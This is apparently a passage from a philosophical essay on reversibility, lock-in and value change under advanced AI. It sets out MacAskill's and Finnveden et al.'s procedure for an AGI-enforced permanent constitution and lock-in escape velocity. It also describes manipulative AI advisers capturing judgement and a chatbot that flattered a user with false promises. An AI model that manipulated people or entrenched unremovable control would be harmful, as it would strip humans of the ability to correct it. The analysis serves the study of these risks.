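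Later research has moved towards practical use. By 2020 Turner and others had extended their method to more complex environments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the idea onward to Grinsztajn and colleagues, who in 2021 trained agents to recognise irreversible actions from the usual order of events, and to guards that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. One such guard, *POLAR* (2026), scores each action between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one that can only be compensated for loses a share that depends on what is lost, and one that uses something up for good scores 0. These newer systems rely on a prepared description of each action and its inverse, much as Waghmare and Sufi do, rather than surveying all possible states of the world.

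### From grid worlds to societies

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is intractable in anything more complex than a grid world. More computing power would not be enough to extend the measure to societies, because some of the difficulties are conceptual. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes several of these, and most of them are worse for a society than for a robot.

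Many real environments are chaotic, so even an agent's ordinary movements eventually change the weather. A strict measure of reversibility would therefore count almost every action as a large disturbance. Societies never return to exactly the same state either, so a convention that applied the test strictly would have to bind everything. The usual remedy is to describe the world coarsely, for instance by whether people can vote and not by who met whom on a given morning, but someone must then decide which features matter.

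Someone must also choose what to compare the change with. Doing nothing is a safe standard for a cleaning robot, but not for an agent driving a car on a motorway or a government facing an epidemic. Using the past as the standard can also cause problems. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world with a sushi restaurant, where an agent that tried to preserve the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. A society that compared every change with the year 2026 would likewise have a reason to prevent changes its members would have made without any adviser.

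The most serious difficulty for the reversibility rule is that measures of reversibility do not distinguish good changes from bad ones unless someone supplies values. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The system would release a small amount of poison rather than a large amount of oxygen. Counting reachable states has the same defect, since eradicating smallpox also put many possible states of the world out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. But the rule was attractive because people could apply it before agreeing on values, and people who disagree about values would also disagree about the weights.

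Turner and colleagues' use of random goals suggests a partial solution. Delegates to a convention could ask how much a proposed change would limit people with very different aims, such as monks, farmers and entrepreneurs. If nearly all of them would lose options they could not regain, the delegates could call the change hard to undo without deciding whose aims are best. The analogy is loose because a computer can draw random goals in a grid world, but nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of moral views.

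The definition of reachability also leaves out whether anyone would want to reverse a change. It takes the maximum over all policies, so it gives the agent's chance of returning to the earlier state if it tried as well as it could. The definition omits motivation because the experimenters decide what the agent wants in a grid world. In a society, the people who could restore the earlier state may be the ones who benefit from the change.

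### Lock-in without locked doors

The most natural definition of lock-in has the same gap. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill objects that defining lock-in as impossible to leave misses some of the central cases. For example, rulers who shape a society to their liking indefinitely could change their minds and alter it, but never will.

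MacAskill prefers the definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability. Suppose that ten forms of government each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. If a war leaves one with a 91 per cent chance and the others with 1 per cent each, the war was a lock-in event, whatever the victors remain free to do.

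Finnveden and colleagues intend the probabilities to be the forecast of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, not anyone's personal hunches. They object to Ord's definition because it requires deciding whose options count, which is difficult when some of the beings involved were created to dislike certain changes.

As they acknowledge, their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly locks in its current best guess from one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. The reversibility rule needs this distinction because the will to reverse concerns what people would want if the change turned out to be a mistake. Mass literacy will probably last as long as civilisation does, but literate people could still decide that it was a bad idea. A group should therefore not bind a conclusion merely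 because its effects are likely to last. It also has to ask what would keep those effects in place if they were bad. The obstacle may be physical, as with extinction, or it may be an institution that defends itself. It may also be people's own wishes, if they have modified themselves or designed their successors to approve of the effects.

### Extinction and the settlement of space

Suppose that an adviser persuades a powerful group that human life does more harm than good, and the group acts on this conclusion. If it succeeds, no one remains to notice a mistake, or with the ability or the will to reverse it. But MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not develop the intelligence to rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will stay habitable. If none did, he gives about an even chance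 that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance that the region stays empty.

By these figures, extinction is certain to be irreversible for humanity, but there is a 75 per cent chance that a coarse description such as "there is a civilisation here" would become true again. Human beings would have no reason to see this as restoring what they had lost. Even for the clearest example of an irreversible act, then, the grade can depend heavily on how the earlier state is described.

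A division of the resources of space is harder to classify, because in principle the owners could give everything back. MacAskill's argument that it would last depends on defence-dominance, meaning that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Robots on each craft would then build up local industry, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Whoever controls the system can then fortify it. If attackers would always need far more resources than defenders, the first owners can keep it for as long as they like.

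The rule has to apply before launch. If a probe travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a recall order sent one year after it left would need another 99 years to catch up, and would work only if the builders had designed the probe to respond to it. Others could not recall a probe against its owners' wishes. Finnveden and colleagues point to a related danger that does not depend on fortifications. If independent groups send out waves of settlers in different directions, the groups may never again be able to coordinate, which would make any reversal that needs everyone's agreement impossible.

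Whether distant star systems would be easy to defend is speculative. MacAskill says only that lasting defence-dominance is plausible, and he notes that on Earth the advantages of castles and trenches did not last. But conquest would be a poor remedy, because it would give a star system a new owner without restoring everyone's chance to decide what to do with it.

### An AI-enforced constitution

Institutions have so far been easier to undo than extinction because they depend on people who die, change their minds or refuse to obey. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove this dependence. MacAskill condenses their argument into a procedure that a dominant state or alliance could follow to make a constitution permanent.

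1. It trains an AGI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the system the power to enforce the text. The system might run the country directly, or all military and police robots might follow the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the trained system in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
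4. It regularly reloads the original and uses it to check whether the systems now in charge still pursue the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

Storage is the easiest part. Suppose that each of five copies has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, and that the errors are independent. If the institution always follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least three copies fail, which happens about once in 100,000 cases. Each additional pair of copies makes failure much rarer. Errors are not independent in events such as a meteor strike, so the copies have to be far apart.

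It is harder to keep the systems' goals from drifting as they learn about new situations. A reloaded copy of the original system would not have drifted, but it would know nothing about what had happened since it was stored, and whoever briefed it could influence its judgment. Finnveden and colleagues propose reloading several copies, briefing them in different ways and letting them debate. An institution that still found some questions unsettling could keep its systems from ever considering them. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical reasoning that might change its values, which would also stop the long reflection.

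Each step removes something that used to bring regimes down. Soldiers have refused orders or joined coups, but loyal machines would not. Rulers die, and their successors have different ideas. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, replacing human soldiers and police would matter much more than immortality. Foreign armies ended Hitler's Reich after twelve years, but a state that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies on Earth.

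The argument shows at most that such an institution is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone will build it, and they are least sure of the part about goals. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to stagnate. However, the attempt could be irreversible even if the AI system ended up with the wrong goals. If a state gave such an AGI system control of its army and police, nobody could remove it, even if nobody wanted it as an enforcer.

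How hard the constitution is to undo also depends on its text. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An enforcer with that goal would protect the amendment procedure as faithfully as everything else, and might make peaceful reversal more secure than it is today. The delegates in the charter example would then have good reason to distinguish between a version that allows amendment and one that does not, although the same machinery would enforce both. Even the open version calls for some caution, since voters who came to rely on the enforcer for advice could lose the will to use their power to amend.

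Two rival countries could bind each other in the same way, without a world government. MacAskill describes a treaty under which both would build their military and police systems to enforce its terms, and each could inspect the other's systems to confirm this. Neither could then withdraw alone. This could prevent wars, but it could also make a hasty agreement permanent. A regime also doesn't need the whole system at the start, because a government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to prepare for the next twenty.

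The same machinery could also enforce the rule's own bindings in a society where everyone has listened to the adviser, as long as the AI system took no part in the discussion. But such a binding would itself be among the hardest things to undo, and people would have to choose its terms before the reflection that was supposed to inform that choice.

### Nine changes, graded

The grades below are the author's own judgement, except for the figure of three in four, which comes from MacAskill's guesses about extinction. Each row assumes that the change has turned out to be a mistake, and "cost" means the reversal cost. On these grades, the reversibility rule leaves the first two changes free and binds the last five. Whether it binds the third and fourth depends on the threshold that a group has chosen.

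| Change | Chance of restoring the earlier state | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research on the welfare of wild animals | Almost certain | Low: money and staff time | Months |
| An ordinary law that parliament can repeal | High | Moderate: harm while the law is in force | A few years |
| An AI-enforced constitution that voters can amend | Fairly high, if the enforcer works as intended | Moderate to high | Years to decades |
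| Clearing an old forest | High for some kind of forest, low for the original ecology | High | A century or more |
| Votes for AI systems that are easy to copy, on a five-year trial | Low: the new voters help to decide on renewal | High | Possibly never |
| Dividing star systems that are easy to defend | Very low: the holders would have to agree | Extreme | Centuries at least, possibly never |
| An AI-enforced constitution with no way to amend it | Close to zero | Extreme | Possibly millions of years |
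| Publishing the design of a weapon of mass destruction | Close to zero | Possibly catastrophic | Never |
| Human extinction | Zero for humanity, perhaps three in four for some other civilisation | Everyone alive and everyone who would have followed | Up to hundreds of millions of years, for the other civilisation |

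## Changes of values that remove the wish to undo them

A group could make every change of values technically easy to undo and still never undo one, because people whose values have changed usually approve of the change. The chance that they correct a mistake is a product:

chance of correcting a mistake = ability to reverse × will to reverse.

Suppose the members of a group have edited their own preferences with a tool that can undo a mistaken edit 99 times in 100, but there is only a 5 per cent chance that they would want to undo it. The chance that the mistake is corrected is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, or about 5 per cent. A flawless tool would raise this to exactly 5 per cent, while raising the chance that they would want to undo the edit to 50 per cent would raise it to nearly 50 per cent.

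The same numbers change the result in the charter example. A charter that people could repeal in three years had a reversal cost of 11, and because waiting would have lost 5, the delegates did better to adopt it at once. But if living under the charter made people approve of it, so that they repealed a bad one only 5 per cent of the time, the expected loss from a bad charter would be about 96. Adopting at once would then be worth about 22, compared with 55 for waiting and 20 for a charter that nobody could repeal. The ability to reverse would probably decline too, since people have little reason to maintain a repeal procedure or an editing tool they never expect to use.

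### Editing minds and designing new ones

The clearest cases involve technologies that do not yet exist. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls precise editing of one's own mind "strong self-modification". He finds it easiest to imagine for digital people, whose minds would run as software, because someone could edit the code or numerical weights that hold their preferences. Biological people might eventually do something similar by altering their neurons and neurotransmitters.

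MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become unshakeably certain that his religion is true. No later evidence could rationally change this belief, so he would have no way to notice a mistake. A political extremist might adopt an irrevocable preference for one party to prove his loyalty. Moderate people might make similar changes if their community expected them to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views it regards as racist or communist.

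A preference can also protect itself. For example, someone may wish to obey a religious teacher and also wish to keep that wish. If offered a way to reverse the change that gave them these wishes, they would judge the offer by their present preferences, including the wish to keep obeying, and might refuse even while admitting that the teacher has made errors. A taste for coffee usually does not protect itself in this way, since someone who likes coffee might not mind taking a pill that made them prefer tea.

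Beings designed to approve of an arrangement will not wish to undo it, even though nobody's mind has been changed. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day choose their children's preferences. A dictator who could design the population would not need to watch it for secret opposition, since it would approve of him. A designed person would also have no earlier values that someone could consult, unlike a person whose values had been edited.

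This could happen without a dictator. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, moral progress depends on each generation forming its views without too much pressure from the last. Well-meaning parents who designed their children to share their morality would remove that source of correction, and neither they nor the children would want it back.

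### Whether persuasion is different

The reversibility rule leaves persuasion unrestricted because later argument can undo it, but in ordinary life people go through many changes of values that they never want to reverse. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had. It adds that even a person's higher-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer) can differ before and after such a change. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that people who emigrate take on values closer to those of their new country.

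Software can have this effect without anyone intending it. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) discusses the philosopher Sharadin's point that a system that recommends films can become more accurate either by learning what viewers like or by showing them the same kind of film until they like it. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure tends to increase liking. A viewer whose tastes have shifted this way finds the recommendations excellent and has no complaint.

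The zealot's edit still differs in kind from an argument, because the edit destroys the capacity to respond to evidence, while someone convinced by an argument can still be persuaded by a better one. But that capacity is useful only if better arguments reach the person. If one adviser is far more persuasive than anyone else and supplies most of what people read, they may never encounter anything that would change their minds, even if their reasoning is intact. Whether persuasion is as hard to undo as editing therefore depends less on the person than on what else the person hears. A group that does not restrict persuasion should at least make sure that its members regularly hear from people and sources the adviser does not influence.

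### Whose verdict counts

Asking people whether a change in their values was good won't settle the matter if an adviser could have made them glad of the opposite change. An adviser could make one group glad that it had given AI systems rights and another glad that it had refused them, so neither group's gladness would be a reason to copy it. Governments face a similar problem with nudges, such as moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria. A common standard is that a nudge should make people better off as they themselves judge. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, points out that this standard is ambiguous when the nudge creates the preference by which people later judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever way they chose.

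Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, argued that standard decision theory suits middle-sized choices but struggles with the very large ones that change who a person is. She had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. Old Person, her name for the man before the choice, did not want the preferences of New Person, the man he became. New Person approved of having them. She asks who could say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf. She favours neither verdict, since Old Person and New Person each judge by preferences that the other rejects.

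Her paper separates opting, in which a person knowingly faces such a choice, from converting and drifting. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI advice can look like opting while it moves people towards conversion or drift, for example when a person accepts the top item on a ranked list of careers. Ji's most extreme case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them for months and promised him a publishing contract. He found out the truth after he waited for an agent who never came, but a mistaken moral view may never lead to an event that contradicts it so plainly.

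The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why neither self is a good judge. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. The earlier self cannot judge such an experience because it does not know what the experience is like. The later self knows, but the choice produced both that self and its approval. *Who Will I Become?* argues that asking people who have been through the experience does not help enough, because the change replaces one's current self with a different one.

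Paul proposes that people decide, from their present perspective, whether they want to discover who they would become, without pretending to know if they would like the result. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her view that people can live authentically in this way even though they will make mistakes. He adds that refusing every such experience also changes a person. For example, his mother never learned to swim as a child, and as she aged she became afraid of any water deeper than her knees.

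An adviser might offer to remove the uncertainty by predicting how the group would feel after the change. Villiger doubts that it could, because it would have to generalise from other people, or from the group's past attitudes to different things. The adviser might also simulate a person's later self for them to talk to. Villiger thinks that talking to a real person who had made the change would serve at least as well, and that a manipulative adviser could use a simulated self to persuade people very effectively. Even a perfect prediction would leave open how much weight to give present and future preferences. Villiger argues that this is a question about what people ought to do, which AI cannot answer for them.

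### The Russian and his wife

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) contains the case that most strongly supports the earlier self. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses these ideals, she should regard her husband as a corrupted later self and not as him. In middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

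Parfit thinks that the wife might plausibly refuse. Normally someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it, whatever its wording. A general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order can still call the attack off. One exception is clouded judgement, as with an addict begging for cigarettes or Odysseus at the mast. But the middle-aged Russian is lucid, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone who, in a sense, no longer exists. Parfit can make sense of this because he thinks that personal identity consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character, which can weaken. He therefore lets the earlier self's verdict stand when the change is deep enough.

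Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the middle-aged man is too different from the young one to release his wife from her promise, then the young man was also too different to give away the older man's inheritance. Parfit himself doubts that a promise can bind its maker's later selves. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed in twenty years, and that the husband keeps many of his memories and traits and therefore has some entitlement to release her.

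Beck's objection applies to any binding that a group sets for its own later members. If the later members are the same people, they can presumably release themselves. If they are different people, the earlier members have restricted someone else and cannot call the restriction self-control. The best reply is to justify the binding by the interests of third parties, as in the case of the peasants. This reply works well for a restriction on giving away galaxies or writing an unamendable constitution, where a mistake would harm outsiders. It works less well for a restriction on what later people may value, which is another reason for the rule to bind mainly actions.

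The Russian's case also shows a risk of waiting. Land is hard to take back from peasants once they have it, so the reversibility rule might favor keeping his estates until he is more certain of his ideals. At fifty he could still give the land away, but he would no longer want to. A society that takes time to reflect before a reform that requires sacrifice also risks losing the will to carry it out, even if it never listens to an adviser.

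### A weighted vote

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a person should score each option with an average of the values of their past, present and future selves, and may weight those selves differently. In his main example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She currently rates police work at 2 and conservation work at 6, but she knows that police training would make her value conformity more, so that her later self would rate police work at 18. If she gives this later self weight w, police work scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 only if w is above one quarter.

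Pettigrew thinks a self should get less weight the further its values are from the present self's, at least on matters relevant to the decision. This is partly because we disapprove of people who reshape their values so that the world will satisfy them more easily, such as someone who makes peace with oppression instead of fighting it. He also follows Parfit in thinking that people care more about selves with whom they have more in common. His view therefore favours the present self, though the later self can still outweigh it. Later selves do seem to need some weight. In an example on OUPblog, a person who loves Disney World would pay a high price now for a pass that is valid only from the age of 80, when they will probably not want it.

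This weighting gives some protection against an adviser that offers bliss. Suppose that the members of the group would rate an edited life at 102 once they were living it, but now rate it at 2 and their present life at 6. If the weight on the later rating were fixed, just over 4 per cent would be enough to make them accept the edit. On Pettigrew's proposal, the weight shrinks as the later rating gets further from the present one. He uses this feature to argue that Fernando has good reason to sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, even though he expects to want the money for his children when he retires, and however strong that wish becomes.

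But the proposal discounts improvements in values just as it discounts corruption. A slaveholder who expected a year among abolitionists to convert him would give little weight to his later self's values, because they would be very far from his own.

### The person who comes to oppose slavery

These difficulties suggest an argument for binding every change of values. The reversibility rule binds whatever is hard to undo. A change is hard to undo if nobody would want to undo it, and people whose values have changed rarely want the old ones back, so the rule must bind all such changes. In practice, it would then preserve the values of whoever adopted it, as a total restriction would.

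The argument fails because genuine moral learning also removes the wish to go back. Someone who once accepted slavery and now sees it as an atrocity will refuse an offer to restore their former opinion, and should. Having little wish to return is not evidence against a good change, because the will to reverse matters only when the change was a mistake.

People's contentment with their new values is good evidence that the values are right only if the method that changed their minds would have left them dissatisfied with mistaken ones. Suppose that a group's new values have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that 99 members in 100 will be content with them if they are. If 95 in 100 would also be content with mistaken values, then learning that a member is content raises the chance that the values are right only to 61 per cent. If only 20 in 100 would be content with mistaken values, the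 chance rises to 88 per cent.

Methods of changing values differ greatly in how much the result depends on the facts. A person may come to oppose slavery by reading what enslaved people wrote and finding that the usual claims about their abilities and happiness were false. If those claims had been true, the reading would have supported them. An edit meant to install opposition to slavery would produce it whatever the facts were, and so would an adviser able to argue equally well for either side. Editing can therefore produce a correct view, but if it produced a wrong one, editing would provide no way to correct the error.

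The rule should therefore apply to changes that stop people from noticing mistakes, even when the new value seems obviously right. It would forbid a society to edit its members so that their opposition to slavery could never change. Without such editing, later people might come to accept slavery again, but a society confident enough to make its good views permanent would do the same with its bad ones.

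This distinction is much harder to apply to persuasion. Members of the group would have to know whether their conversations with the adviser would have led them to the same view even if that view were false. If the adviser has captured their judgement, they will answer that question the way it has led them to. They need some evidence from people the adviser has not yet influenced.

### Asking the earlier self

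One source of such evidence is the members' own past. Before consulting the adviser, members could write down their values, their reasons for them, and the ways they would be willing to have their minds changed. Later they could compare this record with what happened. Since their earlier selves would often reject the result, they would ask whether those selves would have approved of the process.

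This allows for moral learning. A person who accepts slavery might agree beforehand that reading the testimony of enslaved people is a fair way to form an opinion, and then be bound to respect the opinion they formed. Pettigrew gives the gentler example of Giang, who values seriousness above everything but wishes he valued it a little less. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would have this effect. His earlier self would approve of both the process and the result. The same test rules out flattery, hidden persuasion and most forms of editing, because few people would have agreed to them.

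However, the earlier self may have been wrong about processes as well as values. Many slaveholders would have refused to count the testimony of slaves as evidence. The test also misses the most worrying case. Nearly anyone would approve in advance of long, patient conversations with a well-informed adviser, and a manipulative adviser would provide exactly that. A more detailed record, such as one requiring members to hear the best opposing case from someone else, would help a little, but people can only exclude methods they have thought of.

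Someone must also interpret the record, and by then everyone available to read it may have changed their values. The reloaded AI system in MacAskill's permanent constitution is a more powerful record of this kind, and he lists it among the ways to make values last indefinitely. Giving a record authority over later people would have the same effect. So if the record and the group's current values differ, the group should re-examine how the change came about, but its earlier values should not decide the outcome.

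### Keeping some people away from the adviser

The group could also keep some of its members away from the adviser as a comparison. Suppose it divides a thousand volunteers at random. Half consult the adviser for ten years, while the others have the same books and the same time to talk. At the end, 80 per cent of the advised half and 30 per cent of the unadvised half support some new principle. Because the halves were chosen at random, the adviser probably caused so large a gap. If 80 per cent of both halves supported the principle, the group would know it could reach the conclusion without the adviser, although both halves might share an error from before the adviser arrived.

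The comparison shows how much difference the adviser made, but not whether the difference was an improvement. People consult advisers hoping to learn things they would otherwise miss, so the gap of 50 points could come from an excellent adviser or a manipulative one. The unadvised half could ask the others for their reasons and check any that depend on facts or logic, much as a bystander could check a hypnotised mathematician's arithmetic. For the rest they would have only testimony, which Paul thinks is not enough, and the adviser would have helped to shape it.

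It is also hard to keep the volunteers separate, because they have families and friends, and a friend who takes AI advice may be nearly as persuasive as the AI. Within a generation, people without the advice might need their own schools and newspapers, and the group would be denying children a benefit it believes in.

Even a well-separated unadvised half raises the will to reverse only if it has some power, because otherwise its wishes don't affect the people in charge. Suppose that the society makes 100 changes of values, of which 60 are improvements and 40 are mistakes, and that the advised would undo 5 per cent of the mistakes, or 2 of them. If the unadvised half could also reverse changes, and would undo 60 per cent of the mistakes and 50 per cent of the improvements, it would correct 24 mistakes and lose 30 improvements. That would be worthwhile only if a typical mistake did considerably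 more harm than a typical improvement did good. The unadvised might do less damage if they could only delay actions that are hard to undo, because most of the improvements they delayed would still be available later.

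## Small steps that add up, and commitments with an end date

A series of changes can be hard to undo even when each one is easy to undo, so a group that delays every hard-to-undo action can still make a change it cannot reverse. Suppose the delegates from the charter example have rejected a permanent charter that would put AI systems in charge of the courts. Over the next twenty years, their parliament passes twenty ordinary laws instead. An early one lets AI systems draft judgments for human judges to sign. Later ones let the systems decide small claims, then most civil cases. Eventually, another law closes half the law schools because few students still apply. Parliament could repeal any of these laws within a year of passing it, but after the twentieth, the country may not have enough trained judges to run its courts without the systems.

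Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that people could and would undo any one law if it turned out to be a mistake. If these chances are independent, the chance of undoing all n laws is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half at the fourteenth law and is about 36 per cent for 20 laws and 8 per cent for 50. For a 90 per cent chance of undoing all 20, the country would need a chance of about 99.5 per cent on each, and nobody can tell 95 from 99.5 per cent by reading a bill.

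Reversal costs add up too. If each of the twenty laws would cost 2 to undo, each is far below the threshold of 12.5 in the charter example, but undoing all of them would cost 40.

People do not always need to reverse every step. If only three of the twenty laws were mistakes, and parliament could repeal those three alone, the chance of correcting them would be 86 per cent. The lower figure, for repealing all twenty, matters for changes like the court laws, which rely on one another, because repealing only some of them could leave the country with neither system working.

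### When the steps depend on one another

Real steps are seldom independent, and dependence can raise or lower the chance of getting back. The table uses the same 95 per cent chance for a single step and varies only how the steps are related. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| How the steps are related | Chance of undoing all 20 | Chance of undoing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 8% |
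| A single obstacle would block every reversal | 95% | 95% |
| Each reversal helps the next: 95% for the first, 99% for each one after it | 78% | 58% |
| Each new step takes one percentage point off the chance of undoing every earlier step | 4% | Less than one in 100 million |

The single obstacle might be a government that has stopped holding elections, or a population whose judgement the adviser controls. When one obstacle would block every reversal, the country is as likely to be able to undo all fifty steps as any one of them, but there is a one in twenty chance that it can undo none.

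The last row fits the court laws best, because people who might have become judges take up other careers, and each further law makes the earlier ones harder to reverse. Looking at one step at a time is most misleading here, because the newest law always has a 95 per cent chance of reversal. Parliament sees the same reassuring figure every year, even as the chance of reversing all the laws falls.

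A country could learn something about whether it can still undo its steps by practising, for example by running a few courts without AI systems for a month each year. If the main danger is a single obstacle shared by all the steps, undoing any one of them is good evidence that people could undo the others. If later steps make earlier ones harder to undo, the country learns much more by trying to undo an old step than a recent one.

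### Lock-in escape velocity

The most worrying kind of dependence is one in which each step secures the next, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, he imagines that the leaders of a new world government can entrench themselves well enough to very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make a further twenty very likely, and the twenty to secure forty more, without needing the means to rule forever at the outset.

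The lengthening periods account for most of the government's chance of lasting in this example. Suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts ten years, its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. If each period is instead twice as long as the one before, seven periods cover 1,270 years, and the chance of surviving all seven is 48 per cent. If the risk of falling also halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, there is about an 81 per cent chance that the government never falls. For it to have any chance of lasting for ever, its risks of falling must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

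Leaders can also come to control more over time. MacAskill suggests that a group might at first only secure its hold on power, and later make particular laws permanent. Or the whole world might agree to a few minimal moral norms that lead to a much more thorough lock-in without anyone planning it. He thinks the American founders may have already started such a process. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted more than 250 years in recognisable form, and would last far longer if the United States led the development of AGI and built those values into institutions that AI systems enforce.

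He also explains why people would keep taking the next step. Power helps people protect what they value, and leaving the future open can look reckless to someone who fears that fascists might take over. Some of the steps would also have good reasons. If new technology put biological weapons within many people's reach, a government might introduce widespread surveillance as a temporary defence, which would also help it stay in office.

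MacAskill's sequence of ten, twenty and forty years is an illustration, and rivals or mistakes may stop real governments from lengthening their periods. But if he is right that the point of no return can come well before anyone has the tools for permanent control, the reversibility rule has a serious gap. A group that asked only whether it could undo the current step would allow the early steps, which may be the only ones anyone could have stopped.

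### Measuring from a fixed starting point

An obvious repair is to measure every proposal from a fixed baseline instead of from the step before it. Parliament would then consider the cost of returning from the proposed law to the courts as they were before the first one. If each law adds 2 to that cost and the threshold is 12.5, Parliament could pass six laws freely, and the rule would bind the seventh, which brings the total to 14. A law that moved the courts back towards the baseline would reduce the total, so the rule would not bind it.

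The same fix helps with the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, which requires a significant fall in uncertainty about the long run. MacAskill acknowledges that there is no clear line between a significant fall and an insignificant one. In the earlier example, a war raised one form of government's chance of prevailing from 10 to 91 per cent. Twenty-seven elections that each added three percentage points would raise it by the same amount, but someone who compared each election only with the previous one might never identify a lock-in event.

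Choosing the baseline is much harder than using it, because a society changes even without an adviser. If ordinary changes added 1 a year to the difficulty of going back, they would use up the allowance of 12.5 within thirteen years, and the rule would then bind almost everything. Parliament could limit the count to laws about the courts, but people would disagree about which laws those are, since closing law schools, for example, might look like education policy.

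A fixed baseline date can also permit something terrible. If the baseline were 1780, restoring slavery would count as a return, so the rule would not restrict it. Moving the baseline forward every ten years would avoid this, but small steps could again add up to a large change. Parliament could pass six court laws each decade, and after a century the cost of undoing all sixty would be 120.

A group could instead compare itself with members who have not consulted the adviser, if it has kept some apart. Their views and laws would also change over time, so the comparison would measure only how far the adviser had moved the group. But the group would have to keep those members apart for as long as it used them as a baseline.

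The most promising baseline is a list of abilities rather than policies. The group would write down what people must still be able to do, such as remove their government, repeal its laws, hear arguments that the adviser has not influenced, and staff their courts without it. Parliament could then change nearly every law without using up any of its allowance, but the first law that made judges scarce would count against it. People would still disagree about the list, though probably less than about which year's laws to treat as the standard.

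### Laws that expire

A change with an end date lapses unless people act to keep it. Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, that every law should have an end date. He started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden those who come after them. He imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. In a real population, where people are born and die every day, he thought a decision should hold until half of the adults alive when it was made had died. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculated this period as 18 years and 8 months, and rounded it to 19 years.

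Jefferson anticipated the reply that a generation can repeal the laws it dislikes. He answered that the power of repeal would be equivalent to an end date only if a majority could always get its way, but in practice representation is unequal, factions capture councils, and bribery corrupts them. Suppose a parliament passes a contested bill only three times in ten. With the same legislators holding the same opinions, a bad law without an end date survives an attempt at repeal seven times in ten, while the same law with an end date lapses seven times in ten.

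An end date therefore protects people against inertia, but it does much less if nearly everyone has come to want the law. Jefferson's term partly deals with this by giving the decision to a mostly new set of adults, but that works only while older people die and younger ones form their own views. If people stopped ageing, a term based on mortality tables would become very long.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one, but he raised several objections. A government revised so often might lose the respect that age inspires, and each revision could stir up new factions. If the society failed to act in time, it might have no government. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so property would lose value as the end date approached, and people would struggle violently over whether to revive the old rules. Some debts, such as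 those for repelling an invasion, also benefit people not yet born.

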